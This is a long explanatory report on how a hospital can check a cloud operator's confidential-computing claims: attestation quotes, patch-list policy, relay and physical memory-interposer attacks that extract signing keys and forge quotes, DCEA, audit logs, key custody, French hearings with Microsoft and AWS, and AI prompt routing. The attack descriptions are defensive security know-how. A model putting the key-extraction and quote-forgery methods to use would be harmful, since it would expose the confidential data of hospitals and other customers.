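| Service | Firmware hash reproducible from source | Operating system covered by the hashes | Customer's fresh number in the hardware's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine (AMD) | No | Yes, through closed Microsoft software | No, Azure stores a report made at start-up |
| Azure containers (AMD) | No | Yes, but the system is closed | Yes |
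| AWS virtual machine (AMD) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google virtual machine (AMD) | No | No | Yes |
| Google virtual machine (Intel) | No | Yes, through closed Google firmware | Yes |

In Azure's virtual machines, a layer of Microsoft software sits between the customer's operating system and the hardware, inside the protected memory. It could therefore read everything in the virtual machine, and the customer had no way to inspect its code. The layer also imitates a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a machine booted and signs the record. Microsoft was developing an open-source version of the layer, OpenHCL, but wasn't yet using it in these services. A buyer should ask whether Microsoft now uses it in them.

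Only AWS had firmware that outsiders could rebuild, but the hashes in its attestation report covered only the firmware. AWS also modified each customer's system image with a closed-source tool before launch, so the customer couldn't have predicted the image's hash even if the report had included it.

Such services make it harder for individual employees to get at customers' data. A dishonest technician who could once copy a virtual machine's memory would now have to get altered firmware signed off and installed, which needs accomplices and leaves traces. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore go a little far in concluding that the services are, strictly speaking, superfluous because the customer still has to trust the operator. The protection is much weaker against the company as a whole, for example when a court orders it to help, so closed firmware inside the protected part is a serious gap for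 a hospital worried about the CLOUD Act.

Somebody also still has to read the code, even with reproducible builds, and there is a lot of it. The TDX module grew by 34,862 lines between versions 1.0 and 1.5, according to Swidowski and colleagues. Intel's MCHECK component, which verifies the processor's configuration before TDX starts, is closed source, and even Google's reviewers didn't get to see it.

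### Patch levels that pass when they shouldn't

Google's review found a flaw in TDX that let a hypervisor fully take over a confidential virtual machine, and four more that leaked the TDX module's memory. Intel (2026) published an advisory on 10 February, and the reviewers report that new versions of the module fix all five. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

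By default, a hospital's check would not yet reject unpatched machines. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes two versions of the patch list. The "early" version requires a fix as soon as Intel discloses the flaw. The "standard" version, which Intel sends unless the customer asks for the other, requires it 12 months later, which for the February flaws is 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a machine without the February fix can therefore still get the result "up to date", although its hypervisor may be able to take over the hospital's virtual machine.

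The delay presumably gives operators time to update thousands of servers. Fortanix, a security company, complained to Intel in September 2024 that an operator could put off security updates for a year after disclosure without the customer being able to tell, and noted that the gap had once been at most six weeks. Intel has since made it possible to ask for a particular version of the list. The hospital should ask for the early one, download it directly rather than through the operator, and write into the contract how many days the operator has to install a fix. It can also read the version numbers in the quote.

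More flaws will be found. On 11 August, Intel (2026) disclosed further high-severity flaws in the TDX module. The same day, Intel (2026) separately reported that the quote-checking software could return too little detail for customers to judge a platform's security, so the hospital also has to keep its own checking software up to date.

### A valid quote from the wrong machine

Suppose the hospital asks for only its random number in REPORTDATA, without the public key. The operator sets up two virtual machines, a genuine one running the approved software and an altered one that copies everything it receives. The hospital connects to the altered machine and sends its random number. The altered machine passes the number to the genuine one, gets back a genuine quote and forwards it to the hospital. The signature, patch level, hashes and random number are all correct, so the hospital sends the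 disk key to the altered machine.

This is a relay attack, and the public key in the steps above prevents it. The altered machine can still forward the quote, but the hospital encrypts the disk key with the genuine machine's public key, so the altered machine can't decrypt it. If the altered machine substitutes its own public key, the hash in REPORTDATA no longer matches.

The protection depends on the approved software behaving properly. If the genuine machine will put any 64 bytes that a stranger sends into a quote, the altered machine can send its own key and have it included. The software should accept only a random number from outside, and it must never export its private key. The security firm should check both when it reads the source code.

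If another customer starts the same public Linux image on the same firmware as the hospital, both virtual machines can have the same hashes, so the hospital can't tell from the hashes alone which one is its own. Eisoldt and colleagues found that none of the AMD services they examined let the customer give a machine a unique identity at launch. The hospital can get around this by building an image that contains its public key and accepts instructions only from the holder of the matching private key, provided that the hashes cover the whole image.

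### No address in the quote

If the hospital has done all of this correctly, a valid quote proves that a genuine Intel processor with the listed version numbers was running a confidential virtual machine after the hospital chose its random number. It also proves that the machine had started from firmware with the listed hash, had recorded the listed hashes since, and held the private key that matches the public one. A contract or an annual audit can establish far less. The proof assumes that nobody has broken TDX or extracted the processor's keys, and it doesn't show that the software is safe.

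The quote's 584-byte body also has no field for an address, a country or the name of a data centre, and the processor cannot determine where it is. Intel's specification allows optional data elsewhere in the quote that "may indicate the customer, geography, network" or similar details, but the quoting enclave chooses what to put there, so an entry reading "Frankfurt" would not be a measurement of location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the omission matters for security too, because a processor in a dishonest operator's own building, where the operator can tamper with the hardware, can produce an equally valid quote.

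The operator can move the virtual machine to another server after the hospital has checked it. Recent versions of TDX support live migration, which transfers a running virtual machine between servers for maintenance. Software on both servers first checks a policy on versions and settings, but the policy as Swidowski and colleagues describe it has no entry for location, and the virtual machine doesn't detect the move. A hospital that depends on location should refuse migration in the contract or ask for a new quote at short intervals.

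Asking again is worthwhile because every quote from a given machine carries the same platform identifier, so the hospital would notice if a different server started answering. The identifier doesn't give the machine's location, so someone still has to establish which building it is in.

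## Tying an attested machine to a known data centre

The building that houses a machine matters because Intel's and AMD's guarantees for confidential computing do not cover active tampering with the hardware, and researchers showed in 2025 that such tampering takes little money or time.

### Stolen signing keys

Academic researchers published three attacks that year. In each, a person with access to the server attaches a small device between the processor and its memory.

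| Attack | Memory type | Protection broken | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

KU Leuven says its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham used Battering RAM to extract sensitive information from protected servers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap to extract the quote-signing key from a machine in "fully trusted status", according to SecurityWeek. They then extended the attack to newer memory with TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's confidential mode, because an attacker can use them to run AI models without any hardware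 protection.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote full of nonsensical hashes, and Intel's checking software still returned "up to date", the best possible result. With WireTap, they used a forged quote to join a blockchain's test network and received one of its central secrets. Every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to.

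Suppose a software company sells the hospital a records system and says it runs on a server rented from Google. If the system actually runs on a server in the company's own office, and the company has extracted that server's key, the company can sign a quote with whatever hashes the hospital expects. It can then read every record, and all seven steps of the hospital's check still succeed.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for offering no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a separate bulletin on what appears to be Battering RAM. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD did release updates in December 2025 for another flaw that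 requires physical access. But that flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update, whereas the memory encryption is part of the hardware.

In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) promises only partial confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection from replay, in which an attacker puts back old memory contents. Only one of the two modes protects against changes to the memory, and only partially. The encryption works against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, but not against someone who can keep watching it change.

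The manufacturers' position is reasonable for processors in guarded buildings, but a remote customer can't tell whether a processor is in one.

### Matching the two records of a start-up

Rezabek and colleagues propose to close this gap with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds a signature from the data centre's owner to Intel's. They call the result "Proof of Cloud". The owner's signature comes from a TPM. Like TDX, a TPM has registers that software can only extend, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Cloud virtual machines usually have a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the chip. When a confidential virtual machine starts, TDX and the virtual TPM both record the same software, so the hospital can compare the two records.

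| Software | Virtual TPM | TDX quote |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | PCR 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware settings | PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR0 |
| Kernel and start-up parameters | PCRs 2–5 | RTMR1 |
| Applications | PCRs 8–15 | RTMR2 |

The values in the TDX registers and the TPM's PCRs don't match directly, since one TDX register can cover several PCRs. A program inside the virtual machine therefore recalculates comparable values from the TPM's log of start-up events.

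Comparing the two quotes reveals a forged TPM quote if the operator made it without knowing what the virtual machine loaded. But two servers that start identical software record identical values, so a match can't prove that both quotes came from the same server. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and use keys and certificates to identify the server.

### A rented virtual machine and a rented server

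In the simpler of DCEA's two settings, the software company rents a confidential virtual machine, and Google runs everything underneath, including the virtual TPM. The hospital asks for both quotes and compares them. The link to a particular server depends on Google having set up the virtual TPM properly.

In the bare-metal setting, the software company rents a whole server in Google's building and installs its own hypervisor. The hospital can't trust that hypervisor, because the software company controls it. It can rely on the server's physical TPM instead, provided that Google has certified the chip as one of its own. The exchange goes like this:

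1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM's software and a small attestation program. It records the results in PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the key's public half.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
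4. The hospital, which has sent a fresh random number, receives both quotes. It checks the number, Intel's certificates and Google's certificates, and compares the registers.
5. It also checks that the hash in the TDX quote belongs to the key that signed the TPM quote.

The main threat is a relay attack that Rezabek and colleagues call "mix-and-match". The software company runs the virtual machine in its office and forwards all the machine's TPM requests to a genuine server at Google. If the two machines started different software, their registers differ. If the virtual machine's quote contains the hash of a key from a TPM in the office, that hash doesn't match the key at Google. If the company alters the software on the Google server to assist the attack, PCRs 17 and 18 change and the key stops working.

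Rezabek and colleagues also prove mathematically that, if a verifier accepts the evidence, the virtual machine and its TPM are on the same physical machine. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or obtains a false TPM certificate, and that the approved software behaves properly. If the approved virtual TPM answered requests from a virtual machine elsewhere, the office machine could put the hash of Google's key in its own quote, and everything would match. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) lists time limits on replies among DCEA's defences, since a long relay adds delay.

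The checks are fast enough for the hospital to run once per connection. Across 500 runs, a quote from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, a TDX quote on Google's cloud took 0.05 seconds and the comparison took 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues give the total as roughly 0.6 seconds. The checks take longer on bare metal, where the physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and a TDX quote on a local server took 1.1 seconds. Adding the same 0.2 seconds for the comparison brings the total to nearly 1.9 seconds.

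### Why it needs Intel's processors

AMD's report has no runtime registers, so only the launch hash has a counterpart in the TPM. This link is too weak because many servers run the same firmware. Rezabek and colleagues say that DCEA would work on AMD processors if AMD extended its report. Arm's design already has suitable registers, but the researchers knew of no generally available hardware that uses it.

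Even on Intel processors, the choice is limited. In Azure's virtual machines, the TPM and the TDX quote cover different components because of Microsoft's intermediate software layer. In Rezabek and colleagues' market survey, only Google supported both settings, and AWS didn't offer TDX. The French company OVH rented bare-metal TDX servers but offered the physical TPM only by special arrangement. A buyer who wants a European company to guard the hardware could start by asking OVH about that arrangement.

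### Trusting whoever guards the building

With DCEA, the hospital has to trust Google instead of the software company. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party because, they argue, a cloud company that physically attacked its own servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

This works well for the hospital's records system. The software company might save money by running the system in its own office, where it could read the records, while Google has little interest in one hospital's patients. Google's data centres also have guards, cameras and biometric locks, while the software company's office may have only an ordinary lock.

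DCEA helps much less if the hospital rents directly from Google and fears an American court order to Google. Google would hold the server, certify its TPM and, in the simpler setting, run the virtual TPM, so all the evidence that DCEA adds to Intel's TDX quote would come from Google. A state that certified its own data centres would raise the same problem. The hospital could still detect an outsider who diverted its connection to a server elsewhere. If Google cheated on the TPM evidence, the hospital would be no worse off than with the TDX quote alone.

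The argument from reputation is also weaker when a government demands secrecy, because customers may never find out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a physical attack inside a large data centre is hard to hide, because someone has to get equipment past armed guards and attach it to a live machine, and several people will know. The post argues that a government would more likely go through the company's lawyers, and cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the United States issued in 2023. These letters are a poor example because they demand records, which is very different from ordering a company to attack its own servers. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who says that confidential computing is meant to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". That is a realistic goal, and a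 hospital could reasonably decide that it is enough.

DCEA might suit a partner-run cloud better. At S3NS, French staff guard the hardware and could certify the TPMs. PCRs 17 and 18 would show which version of Google's hypervisor was running. The hospital would then need to trust S3NS to secure the building, and somebody would have to inspect that version of the hypervisor.

Some researchers want processors that are secure even against people who have physical possession of them. One design regenerates its signing key from tiny variations in the silicon, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. That project alone has a four-year programme, so the design can't help buyers now.

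### Lists of known processors

A cloud company can also publish a list of its processors. The Ritual engineer complained that anyone could start Google's published firmware at home and get a quote that looked identical to one from Google's data centre. Google has since added a check, which its tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains. The hospital takes the platform identifier from the certificate in the quote and looks it up in Google's public registry. The registry returns the server's location and the date Google last issued its attestation certificates.

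This would catch the software company with the server in its office. The office server's identifier isn't in the registry, and the stolen key doesn't help because Intel's certificate ties it to that identifier. To pass the check, the company would have to extract a key from a server inside Google's building.

Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number in the quote's owner field, so a quote from one virtual machine can't be presented as another's. The tutorial's tool fetches those three details from Google's server, so a cautious hospital should check them against its own records. The location in the registry is coarse. The tutorial's example entry is "us-central1", a region containing several zones.

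Flashbots, a blockchain company where several of DCEA's designers work, has added the registry check to its verification software. It would prefer Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, because any hosting company could adopt them. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from Intel, describes the format. A server's owner or their representative signs a statement that links an identifier in the server's quotes to the owner's name. The customer checks that the identifiers match and decides whether to trust the signer.

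These endorsements are much less useful for data residency than for identifying an owner. The format has a field for the owner's name but none for a place, so the endorsements of two Google servers would not show that one was in Frankfurt and the other in Virginia. Intel's software makes an endorsement valid for five years by default, and the draft includes no way to revoke an individual endorsement. A factory reset gives the server a new identifier, so its old endorsements no longer apply, but the operator has to carry out the reset.

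Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data centre operator could take an endorsed server out of the building. The server would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the cloud company updated its inventory. DCEA has the same weakness, because a server's TPM and certificate would leave with it.

### Enrolment by an auditor

The hospital could instead rely on the Proof of Cloud Alliance's database for checking that confidential workloads run on legitimate cloud hardware. Despite the shared name, the alliance doesn't yet use DCEA. The Ritual engineer describes three planned levels, but only the first was working. At that level, people verify in person that a provider controls a particular machine. The second would add DCEA's cryptographic checks, and the third would add continuous monitoring. The public couldn't yet search the database.

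zkVerify (2025), a company that works with the alliance, described one of the enrolment sessions. The participants used prepared scripts, sent random challenges to the machines, checked the TDX quotes on the spot and shared hashes of the results so that they could compare them. In December 2025 a sixth machine was still to come. At that pace, the method can't cover a large cloud company's servers, but the hospital only needs a few.

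For the hospital, an auditor could visit the Frankfurt site, connect directly to each server and send it a random number. The auditor would check the quote it returns, list the platform identifier with the hall and rack number, and put a tamper-evident seal on the case. The hospital's software would reject any quote whose identifier wasn't on the list. The list has to include every server the operator might move the virtual machine to, so the hospital should pay for dedicated servers instead of sharing the operator's general pool. At each later visit, the auditor would check that the servers were still there with their seals intact.

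A location tag in the TPM takes less work. A technician writes a signed label such as "Frankfurt, hall 3" into the chip's memory, and the TPM includes the label in its quotes. Rezabek and colleagues note that the certificates of virtual TPMs often contain the cloud region and zone. They treat this as a privacy problem and suggest that the virtual machine check the certificate and send the customer only a yes or no. The hospital should ask for the region too, since that is what it wants to know. But a label proves only what somebody once wrote, so it will still read "Frankfurt, hall 3" if the operator moves the server to Virginia.

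Network timing can help between the auditor's visits. The hospital can measure how long a signature made with the private key whose public half is in the quote takes to reach a probe in Frankfurt. If it arrives within a millisecond and the identifier is on the auditor's list, the server is almost certainly still nearby.

An operator that had extracted the key from an enrolled server could still defeat both checks by signing false quotes for an unprotected machine in the same hall. The quotes would have the right identifier, and the reply would be fast. Of these checks, only the seal on the server's case could reveal the attack.

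## Checking whether the operator can read the data

An operator's staff may be able to read a customer's data through their ordinary work, without a stolen signing key. Repairing the machines, updating the software and managing the encryption keys can each give them access, so the hospital in Munich has to check each job separately.

### Six ways in

| Route | How the operator reaches the data | Check | What the check can miss |
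|---|---|---|---|
| Support session | An engineer opens the hospital's files to fix a fault it reported | Approve each session and compare approvals with the access log | Sessions that the operator doesn't class as support |
| Remote administration | Staff log in to maintain the servers | Have a competent person review the commands | A harmful command that the reviewer doesn't understand |
| Layer beneath the virtual machine | The hypervisor copies the machine's memory | Remote attestation of a confidential virtual machine | Closed firmware and physical attacks |
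| Software updates | A new version contains a function that copies records | Compare hashes before and after each update, and have someone read the changes | Changes to services whose code the customer can't see |
| Key service | Programs or administrators use a stored key to decrypt files | Keep the root key elsewhere and log each use | Data that the service has already decrypted |
| Court order | A court compels the company to use one of the other routes | Work out in advance what the company could hand over | An order that the company must keep secret |

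An update may change the code after a system passes inspection. If the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine, it can withhold the disk key from any version whose hash it hasn't approved. It can't do this with a managed database, because the operator runs the software and changes it without asking. Instead, the hospital can require the operator to publish a hash of every release and let an auditor compare the list with the software on the servers. An operator that made a special version to copy one customer's records would then have to publish its hash or run software that isn't on the list.

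The operator can also log in as the customer. Whoever runs the login service can usually reset a doctor's password or create a new account, and the log would then show a doctor opening the record. According to Myra Security, a German security company, the data sovereignty area of C3A, the BSI's catalogue, covers identity providers as well as key management, logging and monitoring. The hospital can run its own login system and compare the logins it approved with those in the cloud's records.

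### The digital escorts

Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department shows how a check on remote administration can satisfy the rules and still achieve little. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, only US citizens with security clearances may access the department's most sensitive data. Because Microsoft also relied on engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems, it hired US citizens with clearances, called "digital escorts", to supervise their work.

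In July 2025, ProPublica reported that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to police engineers with far more expertise. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience. Suppose an engineer in China sends an escort a 300-line script to repair a mail server. An escort who can't read the script can confirm that it ran, but not that it left the mail alone. The escort's clearance doesn't address this risk, because it checks loyalty rather than the script.

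The department had also relied on Microsoft's own description of the arrangement. Microsoft repeatedly said that it had told the government about it, but ProPublica obtained a copy of Microsoft's security plan and found no mention of operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. Pentagon officials did not notice the system for about a decade. However, ProPublica also found that Microsoft had designed it to satisfy officials who were worried about the company's foreign employees, so at least some officials must once have known that such employees existed.

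In response, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. It would not say whether engineers in other countries would replace them or whether it would keep using escorts. It confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for public bodies. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", ProPublica reported. The rules that followed in September banned only staff based in China and required companies to keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

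ProPublica found that the arrangement left data vulnerable to hacking, but not that anyone had stolen them. Still, the Defense Department learned of the weakness from journalists, and a hospital is a far less powerful customer. The hospital should ask who types the commands, who reviews them, and whether the reviewer has the skill to write them. An auditor can test the answer by having a harmless but out-of-place command, such as one that counts the files in a patient folder, added to a maintenance script. If the reviewer lets it through without question, the review offers little protection.

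### Approval prompts

Some operators let the customer approve each support session. For example, an engineer requests two hours of access to a particular database and gives a reason. The operator's system sends the request to a named person at the hospital, who accepts or refuses it. If nobody answers, the request should expire. If the person accepts, the system opens temporary access, closes it after two hours and logs it.

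This form of consent is much better than the blanket permission in Microsoft's standard terms, but the hospital needs to know when the operator can skip the prompt. Operators may reserve the right to act without asking in an emergency, and an American secrecy order could forbid the company to ask. The contract should list every exception and require the operator to report each use of one as soon as the law allows.

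Approval prompts also depend on the person who answers them. If the database fails at night, the doctor on call is likely to approve any request that might restore it. The hospital can reduce the pressure to approve by agreeing in advance what an engineer may see during an outage, such as error messages but not patient records.

### Who writes the log

An access log lists who opened what, when and from where. The operator's software writes the log, so if there are no suspicious entries, either nobody opened the data improperly or the software didn't record it. The record of foreign maintenance that the Pentagon now requires has the same weakness, because the companies keep it themselves.

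The hospital can receive a copy of each log entry within seconds and store it in Munich. The operator then can't edit old entries without the hospital noticing, but it can still leave a session unrecorded. To detect an omission, the hospital needs a second record that the operator doesn't write. The hospital's own key system can supply one, because it logs every decryption request, and so can a database inside a confidential virtual machine. If the key system shows a request at 02:14 and the operator's log shows no activity until 06:00, the hospital has reason to ask the operator about the gap.

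C3A's criteria on keys and logs give a buyer a yardstick here, as long as the hospital includes them in its selection. An audit against them tends to examine whether a logging system exists and works as designed. The hospital can test more directly whether the system records real events:

1. It creates ten invented patients with distinctive names and puts their records in the live system.
2. Over three months, it opens ten support tickets, each of which an engineer can resolve only by opening one of these records. It notes the time of each visit.
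3. It refuses one further request and leaves another unanswered, to see whether access stays closed.
4. One of its own employees logs in during a trip to Zurich, to see whether the log shows Switzerland.
5. It compares its notes with the operator's log, including the engineer's location and the records opened.

If the log omits one session in five at random, ten test sessions have about an 89% chance of revealing at least one omission. If it omits one in twenty, the chance falls to about 40%, so the hospital should repeat the test every year. The operator's support staff shouldn't know which patients are invented.

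The test covers only the channel that the hospital can trigger. An administrator who copies a disk, or a legal team carrying out a secret order, wouldn't go through the ticket system, so even ten perfect entries wouldn't show whether either had read the data. To help detect such access, the hospital can put a working password for an otherwise unused account in one of the invented records. If anyone logs in with it, someone has read the record. This method won't detect a reader who doesn't try the password.

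### Where the key is kept

Cloud storage services normally encrypt each batch of files with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a root key. Anyone who can use the root key can open all the files, so the main thing to check is who controls it.

| Arrangement | What a compelled operator could hand over | What the service can do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator holds the root key | All the records in readable form | Everything |
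| The customer's external system holds the root key | Encrypted files, file names and dates, and any records that the service decrypts while it runs | Nearly everything, as long as the external system responds |
| The customer encrypts before upload | Encrypted files, file names and dates | Store, copy and return files, but not search them |

When the operator holds the key, encryption protects the hospital's data from someone who steals a disk, but does little to protect it from the operator. The operator's key service will decrypt a data key for any program with the right permissions, and the operator sets those permissions.

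External key management looks much stronger, since the root key never leaves Munich. It's easiest to see its limits by following one search:

1. A doctor asks the database for all patients who are allergic to penicillin.
2. The database sends the encrypted data key to the hospital's key system.
3. The key system decrypts the data key, records the request and sends the result back.
4. The database uses the data key to decrypt the records in its own memory, searches them and returns a list.

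After the third step, the operator's software has both the data key and the readable records. A technician with access to the server's memory, or an altered version of the database, could copy them, and the hospital's key system would record only an ordinary request. Many services also keep the data key for a while to save time. If a database keeps it for an hour, someone could read 10,000 records during that time without adding a line to the hospital's log. A request may include a reason, such as "customer search", which the hospital's system can use to accept or refuse it, but the operator supplies that reason.

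External keys therefore let the hospital cut off future access, including its own doctors' access, but they don't stop the operator from reading data in use. The hospital can test this cutoff on a copy of the system filled with invented patient records. It blocks the key and times how long the database keeps answering searches. If the answers stop after 40 minutes, the service keeps data keys for up to 40 minutes, so the hospital's key log can have gaps of that length.

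Encrypting data before upload removes the problem because the operator never receives a usable key. Numeum (2025), a French technology industry association, describes the same principle in end-to-end encrypted messaging, where even the service provider can't read the messages. It adds that decrypting them would require a backdoor, which criminals could also exploit. An update could add such a backdoor, so the hospital should get its encryption program from someone other than the cloud operator. A web page that encrypts files in the doctor's browser isn't enough, because the operator can change the page at any time.

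File names and dates can reveal a lot on their own. A file called "Weber_psychiatry" that changes every Tuesday reveals most of what Weber would want to hide. The hospital should therefore encrypt the names too, or replace them with random numbers. A compelled operator could also keep the encrypted files for decades, so the encryption algorithm must stay secure for as long as the records are sensitive.

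If the hospital encrypts its records before uploading them, the cloud can store them but can't search them, sort them or pass them to an AI model. For those jobs the hospital needs a confidential virtual machine that has passed remote attestation.

### The testimony in the French Senate

French senators put the legal question directly to Microsoft in 2025, during an inquiry into public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists the witnesses for 10 June as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector.

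According to the Sénat's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, an English summary of the inquiry's report, the committee asked for a guarantee that French citizens' data hosted by Microsoft would never go to foreign authorities without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that." heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question was about data Microsoft holds through UGAP, the purchasing body that supplies schools and town halls.

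Carniaux said that Microsoft promises in its customer contracts to resist requests that are not well founded, and that it asks for precise justification and tries to redirect the authorities to the customer. He added that its transparency reports showed no European company had been affected in recent years. Lagarde said that since January 2025, under a contractual guarantee, European customers' data had not left the EU "whether at rest, in transit, or being processed", according to PPC Land. But the witnesses conceded that Microsoft would comply with a valid order. "If we are compelled, we provide the data," ActuIA, a French news site about AI, quotes them as saying.

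Lagarde's guarantee covered the data's location, not access to it. Carniaux's answer revealed less than the headlines suggested, because the senators asked for a promise covering all cases and all time, which a truthful lawyer for any company subject to American courts would have refused to give. His answer confirms that the law applies, but a buyer also needs to know how often orders under it succeed and whether the company can read the data it would have to hand over.

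### What Microsoft and AWS told the deputies

Both questions came up again on 13 May 2026, when a committee of France's lower house heard Microsoft, AWS and Google under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, asked whether a company must hand over French data once a judge has confirmed an American request and all appeals have failed. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the company could contest requests in court and offered a fuller answer in writing. Arnaud David of AWS called the situation hypothetical. Chatelain concluded that, since neither had said no, the answer was yes. Only Google's representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, said plainly that the company cooperates with judges, including American ones, and answers their requests even if the material is unusable.

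The disclosure figures come from the companies themselves. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. A year earlier, Carniaux had told the senators that there had been none involving a European company, so either the disclosure came later or the two statements count different customers. David repeated AWS's claim that it had made no such disclosures and said that this included secret requests. Google's representative said that American law bars Google from being that precise about intelligence requests, so it publishes only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Philippe Latombe, the committee's chair, said he couldn't see how a company could publish an exact count when some of the requests are secret. His doubt is reasonable, and a buyer shouldn't rely on these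 reports for anything except ordinary criminal warrants.

De Bilbao said that Microsoft cannot supply data when the encryption keys are in the customer's vault and confidential computing is used, or when the data are in a cloud certified under SecNumCloud. Confidential computing is needed because external keys alone leave the data readable in the server's memory. The location of the vault also matters. Microsoft sells a key storage service called Key Vault, and a customer who keeps the keys there has left them on Microsoft's machines. The customer should instead keep root keys on its own premises or with a third party, which Microsoft now allows.

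David made a broader claim for AWS, saying that Nitro, the system under AWS's virtual machines, prevents the company from accessing customers' data, so it would be technically unable to comply with an order. David added that customers can also encrypt their data with keys managed by AWS or held by outside firms such as Thales. Keys that AWS manages give the hospital much less protection against an order addressed to AWS.

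Independent reviews cover only part of these systems. NCC Group's review of Nitro supports David's statement about rented virtual machines, but not about every database or AI service that AWS runs on top of them. Microsoft says it gives ANSSI read-only access to a selection of its source code, but reading code doesn't show which version is running. Eisoldt and colleagues' findings on closed firmware in confidential virtual machines remain the best public evidence on the layer beneath the customer's system, and they date from early 2025.

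ANSSI's certification of S3NS, the Thales company that uses Google's technology, goes further because it examines the operator as well as the product. According to Geraud de Lescazes, Google has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. But the certificate covers infrastructure, platforms and containers (packages for running software), not ready-made applications such as email or office software. A hospital that buys an application on S3NS's marketplace has to check its maker separately.

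### Encryption or ownership

Microsoft and AWS argue that a court can only obtain what the company is able to produce. If the company holds encrypted files but not the key, it can fully comply with an order without revealing the files' contents. This argument applies under any law. Microsoft's promise to fight requests in court is weaker, because the company can lose and some intelligence requests involve no individual warrant to fight. For example, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from cloud providers without individual warrants.

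The opposing view is influential in France. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the Senate's law committee, Senator Olivia Richard (2025) relays ANSSI's opinion that encryption, anonymisation and splitting up the data don't protect customers adequately, notably because the keys are mostly in the cloud too. She concludes that only a provider outside the reach of foreign law offers a serious guarantee.

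ANSSI's reason describes what customers usually do. It doesn't apply to a hospital that encrypts its archive in Munich and keeps the key there, so the word "only" is too strong for such an archive. The penicillin search is the better argument for ownership, because the operator's software must read the data to do the search. Encryption then protects the records only if the hospital can verify that software, which it can't do for most ready-made services.

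European ownership also leaves gaps. A French or German operator that runs American software still installs American updates, and CISPE's complaint about C3A shows how a European company can meet ownership rules while its subcontractor has an American parent. The Senate's inquiry distrusted even Bleu, a cloud that Orange and Capgemini run with Microsoft's technology, though it worried that the American supplier might cut off access to the technology. European ownership doesn't stop a dishonest technician or an intruder either, so the hospital needs the logs and approvals whoever owns the company.

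Services with SecNumCloud certification also cost about 25% to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones, according to a French Court of Auditors figure that Richard cites. The law committee therefore narrowed a bill that would have required immunity from foreign law for all public cloud contracts. Its version covers only sensitive data, exempts towns with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and takes effect in 2030. ANSSI told the committee that not all public data are equally interesting to foreign powers.

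The hospital can choose differently for each system. It can encrypt its old X-rays and backups before upload and store them with almost any operator, since an American court would get nothing readable. For the live database, it can use a confidential virtual machine if an independent party has checked the firmware, and otherwise a European operator. The case for a European operator is stronger for a ready-made email service, because its spam filter has to read each message on the operator's own machines.

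## Checking which AI model answers and where it runs

The hospital in Munich also wants an AI model to summarise its patient records. The model has to process the text itself, so the operator's machines handle every prompt in readable form unless the service uses confidential computing. Both the machine and the model can change from one request to the next, and the hospital would notice only a slightly different summary.

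### Why prompts travel

Large AI models run on GPUs and similar chips, which are expensive and often scarce. Operators get more use out of these chips by sending each prompt wherever some are free, which may be another country. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) presents worldwide routing as a way to absorb bursts of traffic on Bedrock, the company's service for renting AI models. The customer sends prompts to an endpoint, a fixed network address, which may pass them on to machines elsewhere.

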